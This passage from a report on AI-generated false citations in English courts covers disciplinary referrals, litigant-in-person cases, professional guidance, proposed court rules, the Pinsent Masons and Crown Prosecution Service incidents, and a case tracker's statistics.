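Rule 1.4 is the only one of these that covers the client's own acts and omissions. It also lacks the words "knowingly or recklessly", which appear in the equivalent rule for barristers, so a solicitor could perhaps break it in good faith. But the citations did not deceive Dias, and it is hard to see how anyone could attempt to mislead a judge by accident. A breach of the duty of competence would be much easier to prove, because Hussain had admitted the facts that establish it.

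Rule 2.4 is relevant to the 27 real cases. Rose reports that the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal applied it in 2026 to Abhishek Kumar, the lawyer it struck off after he used AI in his own defence. Kumar had cited two cases for propositions they did not support, and the tribunal treated these as unarguable submissions. In *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Abhishek Kumar* (2026), the tribunal also decided that typographical errors in citations were not serious enough to be misconduct. A wrong year or page number is therefore unlikely to count as misconduct, but citing a real case for a point it does not support can.

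### No contempt, but a referral

Sharp and Johnson were satisfied that Hussain had not realised the citations were false, so his conduct did not meet the threshold for starting contempt proceedings. They pointed out that any attempt to deceive Dias with an invented decision attributed to her "was always going to fail".

This is good evidence that nobody planned a deception. It also shows how little Hussain had checked, since searching for the one decision attributed to the judge who would read his statement would have exposed the problem.

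Forey had cited five non-existent cases and met the threshold. Al-Haroun's solicitor, Hussain, did not meet it, although the papers in that claim contained 18. The outcomes differed because Hussain admitted his fault at once and gave an explanation that his client confirmed, whereas the court did not believe Forey's account of where her cases had come from.

Lonsdale argued that the court need take no further action because Hussain had already reported himself. The judges still referred Hussain to the SRA for "a lamentable failure to comply with the basic requirement to check". A regulator can act on carelessness, which is not enough for contempt. A referral by the court also gives the regulator the judges' findings, so it need not rely on the solicitor's own account.

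The court did not refer the barrister who had reviewed the papers. He had not put them before the court, he had advised against the application, and he had apparently played no further part. The judges accepted that there was "scope for argument" about whether he should have commented on the citations. But nobody had taken a note of his advice, and there seemed to be a dispute about what he had said. They left Hussain free to complain to the BSB himself. The decision seems fair on that evidence, although it leaves open what a barrister should do after noticing false citations in a document someone else intends to file.

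### People without lawyers

Litigants in person have also put forward false authorities that they said came from someone else. Sharp and Johnson summarised two examples in the appendix to their judgment.

In Harber v Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs (2023), Harber appealed against a penalty for failing to notify the tax authority of a capital gains tax liability. She gave the tribunal the names, dates and summaries of nine earlier decisions that supported her case, which she said "a friend in a solicitor's office" had provided. None was genuine. When the tribunal asked whether an AI system had generated them, Harber said it was "possible" but could not see that it made any difference, because there must be other cases to the same effect. She then asked how the tribunal could be sure that the tax authority's cases were real. The tribunal replied that the authority had supplied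 full copies, and that anyone could read the judgments on free public websites, which Harber had not known existed.

In Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet, where Mr Justice Kerr reluctantly decided against contempt proceedings, the appellants were challenging the registration in the High Court of a Danish judgment for just over €5.8 million. They said their "extensive legal network" had supplied the summary of the non-existent case. Kerr thought the summary read like the work of a lawyer whose first language was not English, so it may not have come from AI. He also noted that nobody could compel the appellants to identify the supplier, which made it harder to prove what they had known.

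Like these litigants, Hussain had relied on someone else's research, and like the Olsens he escaped contempt proceedings. But he also had professional duties and a regulator to enforce them. Not knowing about the free databases was a plausible excuse for Harber, a taxpayer, but no solicitor could use it. The court treated Al-Haroun much as it might have treated a litigant in person, even though he had a solicitor. It accepted his apology, found that he had not intended to mislead anyone, and concentrated on the lawyers.

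### What happened to the claim

Primus Solicitors stopped acting for Al-Haroun on 30 May, a week after the disciplinary hearing. Al-Haroun attributed this to "financial and logistical constraints". He represented himself on 18 and 19 June, when Mr Justice Foxton heard the defendants' applications to end the claim and Al-Haroun's own application to rewrite it.

By then the false citations had damaged Al-Haroun's credibility. On 9 May, the same day as Dias's referral, he had served an expert report on Qatari law in the name of Youssef Awad, an Egyptian professor. The defendants' expert replied that most of the legislation it cited was irrelevant to the points argued. The report also relied on unpublished judgments that nobody had produced. The defendants' solicitors repeatedly tried to confirm with Awad's law firm that he had written it. Al-Haroun called this intimidation, but Foxton thought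 it understandable, given the events that led to the Hamid referral.

Foxton eventually accepted that Awad existed and had prepared the report, but he could not rely on it to any significant extent because it contained many basic errors. He did not find that AI had caused them. Al-Haroun had also filed his own reply, describing what Awad "would argue" in answer to the criticisms. Foxton ruled this inadmissible as expert evidence.

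On 26 June Foxton dismissed the claims without a trial. They were too late, because Qatari law allowed three years from when Al-Haroun knew of the damage and who was responsible. The events dated from 2013 and 2014. Even if time ran only from February 2017, when a Swiss court rejected a challenge to the arbitration award, the period had ended about four years before he sued in March 2024. The losses also belonged to companies, not to Al-Haroun personally. Foxton accepted that the bank's letter was arguably false and dishonest, and said he could well understand the sense of grievance. If he had not dismissed the claims, he would have halted them because Qatar was the more suitable place to hear them.

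None of these reasons depended on the 45 citations, so accurate research on the deadline application would probably not have saved the claim. If a lawyer had independently researched the time limits, Al-Haroun might have learned much earlier how weak the claim was.

### The SRA referral

The SRA does not appear to have published any outcome for Hussain or Primus Solicitors by early December 2026. Neither name is among the 50 entries in the SRA's *Recent decisions*, but that list covers only 7 September to 13 November 2026, and the SRA does not publish every decision. Kingsley Napley (2026) summarised the case in July and mentioned the referral but no result.

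The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal heard its first case of this kind, Kumar's, on 29 July 2026, so it had not tried Hussain over the false citations before then. The SRA may still be investigating, or may have closed the matter without publishing a decision.

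## Professional guidance before and after the judgment, and the cases that followed

Lawyers in England and Wales had received many warnings about AI before either case reached Sharp and Johnson in the High Court. The court quoted from four documents, the oldest from October 2023, and concluded that guidance alone was not working.

### The guidance already in place

In October 2023, the Bar Standards Board published a blog post about Mata v Avianca, the New York case in which a lawyer filed fictitious cases from ChatGPT. The Board reminded barristers that their core duties make them responsible for their research and arguments, whatever tool they use. The post created no rules, but the duties it described already bound every barrister.

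In November 2023 the SRA published a Risk Outlook report on AI in the legal market. The court quoted a passage in which the SRA warned that language models are prone to highly plausible errors, but did not say what solicitors should do about that risk.

Judges received their own guidance in December 2023, updated in April 2025. It advised them not to enter information into public AI tools unless it was already in the public domain, and to check any output before relying on it. It described AI as a poor way to find new information that the user cannot verify independently, but possibly useful for recalling material the user would recognise as correct. Sharp and Johnson considered this advice just as relevant to lawyers.

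The Bar Council, which represents barristers, gave lawyers the most direct advice in its *Considerations when using ChatGPT and generative artificial intelligence software* (2024). It told barristers not to take a model's output on trust and to maintain proper procedures for checking it. It warned that misleading the court by accident would still be incompetent and grossly negligent, and might well lead to disciplinary proceedings. The current version states that it is not "guidance" for the purposes of the Bar Standards Board's Handbook, so a barrister who ignores it would face discipline for breaching the core duties, not for disregarding the document.

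Sarah Forey signed the grounds in Ayinde's case seven months after the Bar Council issued this warning. Abid Hussain filed his client's research about a year and a half after the SRA's report.

### What the court demanded

In paragraph 82, the court said these cases showed that guidance on its own was "insufficient to address the misuse of artificial intelligence". Two cases can support that conclusion because they show that some lawyers were not following the guidance, though not how many others had read it and checked their citations.

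In paragraph 9, the court demanded "practical and effective measures" from regulators and from individual leaders in the profession, such as heads of chambers and the managing partners of law firms. Their measures must ensure that everyone providing legal services in England and Wales understands and complies with their duties when using AI, wherever and whenever they qualified. No manager could guarantee that. The court did not specify the measures, so a firm could choose between training, spot checks and limits on which tools its staff may use.

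The court said the profession could expect it to ask, in future Hamid hearings, whether leaders had fulfilled their responsibilities. It also sent the judgment to the Bar Council, the Law Society (which represents solicitors) and the Council of the Inns of Court (the joint body of the four societies to which barristers belong). It invited them to consider "as a matter of urgency" what further steps to take.

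### The revised guidance

The Bar Council revised its guidance on 25 November 2025. The new version covers products made for lawyers, such as Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, as well as general chatbots. The Bar Council accepts that the specialist products may hallucinate much less often, but cites the 2024 Stanford study as evidence that they still do. Barristers must therefore check that each authority exists and supports the point. Their professional responsibility is the same whichever kind of tool they use.

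Forey's side had suggested that her chambers lacked textbooks and legal databases, but Sharp and Johnson treated this as marginal mitigation at most. In its revised guidance, the Bar Council also points out that the Inns' libraries offer research training, in person and remotely, and will supply documents to any barrister.

The revised guidance's account of Ayinde is slightly inaccurate. It states that Mr Justice Ritchie "unequivocally" found the conduct improper, unreasonable and negligent, but in the end he was sure only that it was improper and unreasonable. The larger limitation is that the guidance is still advice. It sets out more clearly what barristers should do, but does not give heads of chambers a way to check whether they are doing it.

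The SRA went a little further in 2026 with its warning notice on the misuse of AI, which linked such misuse to specific rules of conduct. The judiciary also reissued its guidance in October 2025. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* quotes that guidance as saying that lawyers who use AI responsibly do not normally need to mention it, depending on the context. Until the profession is familiar with the technology, judges may have to remind individual lawyers of their obligations and confirm that they have verified their citations. If a litigant in person seems to have used a chatbot, the judge should ask what checks they have made.

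### Proposals for court rules

The Civil Justice Council is an official body that keeps the civil justice system under review. It decided in January 2025, before Ayinde's case became a scandal, to examine lawyers' use of AI, and published its interim report on 17 February 2026. Its working group, led by the senior judge Sir Colin Birss, considered whether the courts need new procedural rules or whether professional guidance is enough.

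| Document | Interim proposal |
|---|---|
| Statements of case, which set out a party's claim or defence | No AI declaration, provided the document names the lawyer taking responsibility |
| Skeleton arguments, which outline a party's legal submissions | The same |
| Witness statements for use before trial | Probably the same, with alternatives for consultation |
| Trial witness statements prepared with a lawyer | The lawyer declares that AI did not generate, alter or rephrase the evidence |
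| Expert reports | The expert names the AI tools and explains their use, apart from administrative uses such as transcription |

The distinction is between argument and evidence. A lawyer who signs an argument already has a duty not to mislead the court. The working group also expected AI to become so integrated into legal software that lawyers would struggle to say when they had used it, and feared that declarations would cause further questions and delay. A trial witness statement, by contrast, should be in the witness's own words. If AI rephrases or strengthens it, the judge may be assessing evidence that the witness never gave.

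Some courts in other countries have set different rules. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires lawyers to disclose generative AI on the first page of a brief. In New South Wales, lawyers who use AI for written submissions must confirm in the document that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. Singapore does not require disclosure in advance, but its courts may ask whether a user has followed their guidance.

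The main English proposals would not have required a declaration for any of the false citations in Ayinde or Al-Haroun. Forey's were in her grounds for judicial review, and Hussain's were in a witness statement about a procedural deadline. Even a required declaration about AI might not have caught Forey's, because she denied using it. The New South Wales approach seems more promising for false citations, because lawyers who must certify that they have checked their citations have a reason to do so, and would find it hard to excuse a false certificate. A version that applied whether or not the lawyer had used AI would be better still. However, English lawyers already have a duty to check, and a careless lawyer may sign a standard certificate without checking.

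The proposals are not yet rules. In mid-November 2026, the Civil Justice Council's project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, still listed only the interim report.

### Pinsent Masons

Pinsent Masons, a large international law firm, had the kind of internal AI policy that paragraph 9 might seem to require. It warned staff that AI could fabricate material, made them accountable for work done with it, and required an appropriately qualified person to check that work. The High Court's *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026) describes how three of the firm's solicitors nevertheless missed a false quotation.

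The case was a routine application to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to someone else in a single order, because he was changing firms. Judges almost always deal with such applications on paper, and nobody opposes them. The draft order would also have released him from liability for his work as a liquidator. On 20 March 2026 Judge Mullen, who sits in the specialist insolvency court, asked what power he had to grant that release.

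The firm replied on 30 March that rule 12.37(5) of the Insolvency Rules contained an express power, and set out its text in italics. Mullen knew that part of the rules and was surprised. He checked the government's legislation website and found that the real rule 12.37(5) concerns who may apply when an administrator is leaving office. The words in the letter appeared nowhere in the rules.

A recently qualified solicitor, known in the judgment as Lawyer A, had put the judge's question to an AI program the firm was piloting. The firm gave the court 59 pages of the exchanges. The program first suggested rule 12.39, which is about inspecting court files. Lawyer A asked about rule 12.37 instead and then requested the exact wording of paragraph 5. The program generated a false text, with a recommendation to verify it on the legislation website.

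Similar warnings appeared on the day the letter went out. When Lawyer A asked where the quotation had come from, the program's answer was that Lawyer A had supplied it. Lawyer A then described it as more of a paraphrase, and the program's reply was to either check the rule or present the words as a paraphrase. Lawyer A removed the quotation marks but left the italics and the introduction "which provides as follows". The letter went to the court nine minutes after the last warning and, as far as the evidence shows, nobody had opened the rule.

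Two supervisors had approved the draft. Steven Cottee, the partner in charge, took the quotation at face value. Samantha Poulton, a senior associate, gave the letter only a cursory review because Cottee had already looked at it. Neither knew that Lawyer A had used AI for it, and Poulton did not then know that AI could hallucinate. But either of them could have checked the letter without knowing about the AI, because it rested on one short rule that they could have looked up in a few minutes.

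The second letter made things worse. After the court pointed out the problem on 14 April, Lawyer A pasted the genuine rule into the program. This time it correctly reported that the quoted words did not exist and drafted a letter admitting the error. Lawyer A asked it to add a reason for having referred to rule 12.37(5). Poulton, who thought that Lawyer A had summarised several provisions, asked for an explanation to that effect, and Lawyer A pasted her message into the program. The resulting letter, which Cottee did not see, told the court that the text was a "summary conclusion" and had never been a direct quotation. Mullen wrote that a truthful explanation and an apology at that stage might have ended the matter, apart from the clients' costs.

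Mullen held a hearing on 18 May and gave judgment four days later. He accepted that Cottee and Poulton had not intended to mislead him. Lawyer A's exchanges with the program could look like an attempt to create a cover story, but they were also consistent with serious carelessness, and Lawyer A had told it "we don't want to mislead". Mullen thought it disproportionate to pursue contempt further. The firm had already reported itself to the SRA and agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs. He publicly admonished the firm and the two supervisors, and required the firm to send the SRA his judgment. He did not name Lawyer A, who had not given evidence, because he would first have had to invite representations and spend more court time on the case.

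Mullen quoted paragraph 9 in full. One of the firm's senior risk lawyers gave the court its AI policy and the chat records, and the chair of its innovation board described new safeguards. But the judge did not rule on whether the firm's leaders had done enough beforehand, and he left it to the SRA to consider what training Lawyer A had received. So the case shows that courts will obtain evidence about a firm's systems, but managers can learn little from it about what would satisfy a judge.

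### The Crown Prosecution Service

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales and represents foreign authorities seeking extradition. In *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (2026), two people appealed to the High Court against extradition to Romania. The CPS cited two cases that do not exist, Vlad v Romania and Jeziorski v Poland, to show that the courts still followed a House of Lords decision on the minimum length of sentence.

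The CPS document was dated 3 June 2025, three days before Sharp and Johnson gave judgment, so the original error cannot show the judgment's effect. The later failure to catch it is more revealing. A barrister for the Romanian authorities repeated the citations in a second document on 12 June, and another judge allowed the appeals to proceed in September without noticing the error. The barristers left both cases out of their main written argument on 2 February 2026 but did not tell the court why. The next day, the appellants' lawyers told the CPS that they could not find the cases.

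In a letter of 3 March, the CPS told the court that the citations had probably come from AI. It said the critical failing was that the reviewing lawyer had not properly checked the document before filing it. Managers examined 78 other cases the same lawyer had handled and found no similar problems. They reminded extradition staff of their duties, reviewed internal processes and shared the lessons more widely. The CPS judged the risk of recurrence low.

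In that letter, the CPS also wrongly said that its barristers had not noticed the false cases until the appellants raised them. The junior barrister had independently told the CPS about them shortly before. The CPS corrected the mistake and apologised again in June, after Mr Justice Sweeting had repeated it in a draft judgment.

Sweeting dismissed the appeals on 8 July. He found that the false citations had not affected the argument or the result, and accepted the CPS's apology and its assurance that nobody had tried to mislead the court. His judgment records no referral to a regulator, although Sharp and Johnson had said that one was likely to be appropriate for false citations. The CPS's thorough review may explain the leniency, but it is hard to see why a public prosecutor should be less likely to be referred than a solicitor in private practice.

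On 21 April 2026, seven weeks after the CPS described its improvements, one of its senior prosecutors decided to continue prosecuting a boy over something he had allegedly done when he was 11. Her written record referred three times to "R v J", a 2024 decision that does not exist. A Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision to continue the prosecution six days later. The CPS disclosed the record on 7 October, less than two weeks before the High Court heard the boy's challenge. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) gives the chronology.

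The prosecutor told the court that she had meant to refer to R v JTB, a genuine House of Lords decision of 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the principles she had relied on were not in that case either. Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference to the outcome, because the principles she had applied were not wrong in law. That decided the challenge to the prosecution but left her professional conduct unexamined. The judges announced no further action and did not explain how the citation had got into the record. They made no finding that AI was involved.

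The second case is therefore uncertain evidence about AI but fairly strong evidence of a failure to check. The CPS had just reminded staff about accurate citations, and a search for "R v J" in an official database would have exposed the problem, whatever its origin. The false case was in an internal record that the boy's lawyers saw only because he had gone to court, so similar mistakes in decisions that nobody challenges may never be discovered.

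### Counting the cases

The barrister Matthew Lee keeps the best-known British list of AI hallucinations and fake citations in legal cases. He knew of two or three cases when he first wrote about the subject in February 2025. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 by late October 2026. About 64% involved litigants in person, 18% involved lawyers or their teams, and the other 18% were mixed, unclear or something else. Employment tribunals accounted for 24% of the entries and the High Court for 17%.

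Lee cautions that these figures include suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones, and that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI or behaved dishonestly. His classification is provisional. The category for litigants in person includes lawyers representing themselves, and some entries may concern the same judgment. He also warns that the shares do not show which group makes more errors. Comparing lawyers with litigants in person would require knowing how many documents each group files.

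The same gap makes it impossible to tell from the total whether Sharp and Johnson's judgment changed lawyers' behaviour. Suppose lawyers filed 10,000 documents using AI in one year and 1%, or 100, contained a false citation. If they filed 40,000 the next year and the rate fell to 0.5%, there would be 200, so the number of incidents would have doubled even though the error rate had halved. Nobody has published reliable figures for the number of AI-assisted filings in English courts.

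The count also depends on how many false citations are detected. After June 2025, judges and opponents had more reason to look up unfamiliar cases, so they probably caught a larger share of the false ones. An incident also has to appear in a decision that Lee can find, which can take a long time. The CPS filed its false extradition citations in June 2025, but Sweeting's judgment did not appear until July 2026. Sorting the entries by date of judgment would wrongly place that error after Ayinde.

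Most of the people on Lee's list were not lawyers, and the professional duty in the judgment does not apply to them. A better test would check every citation in random samples of documents that lawyers filed before and after June 2025. That would give an error rate for each period, although improvements in the AI tools could still explain some of the difference.
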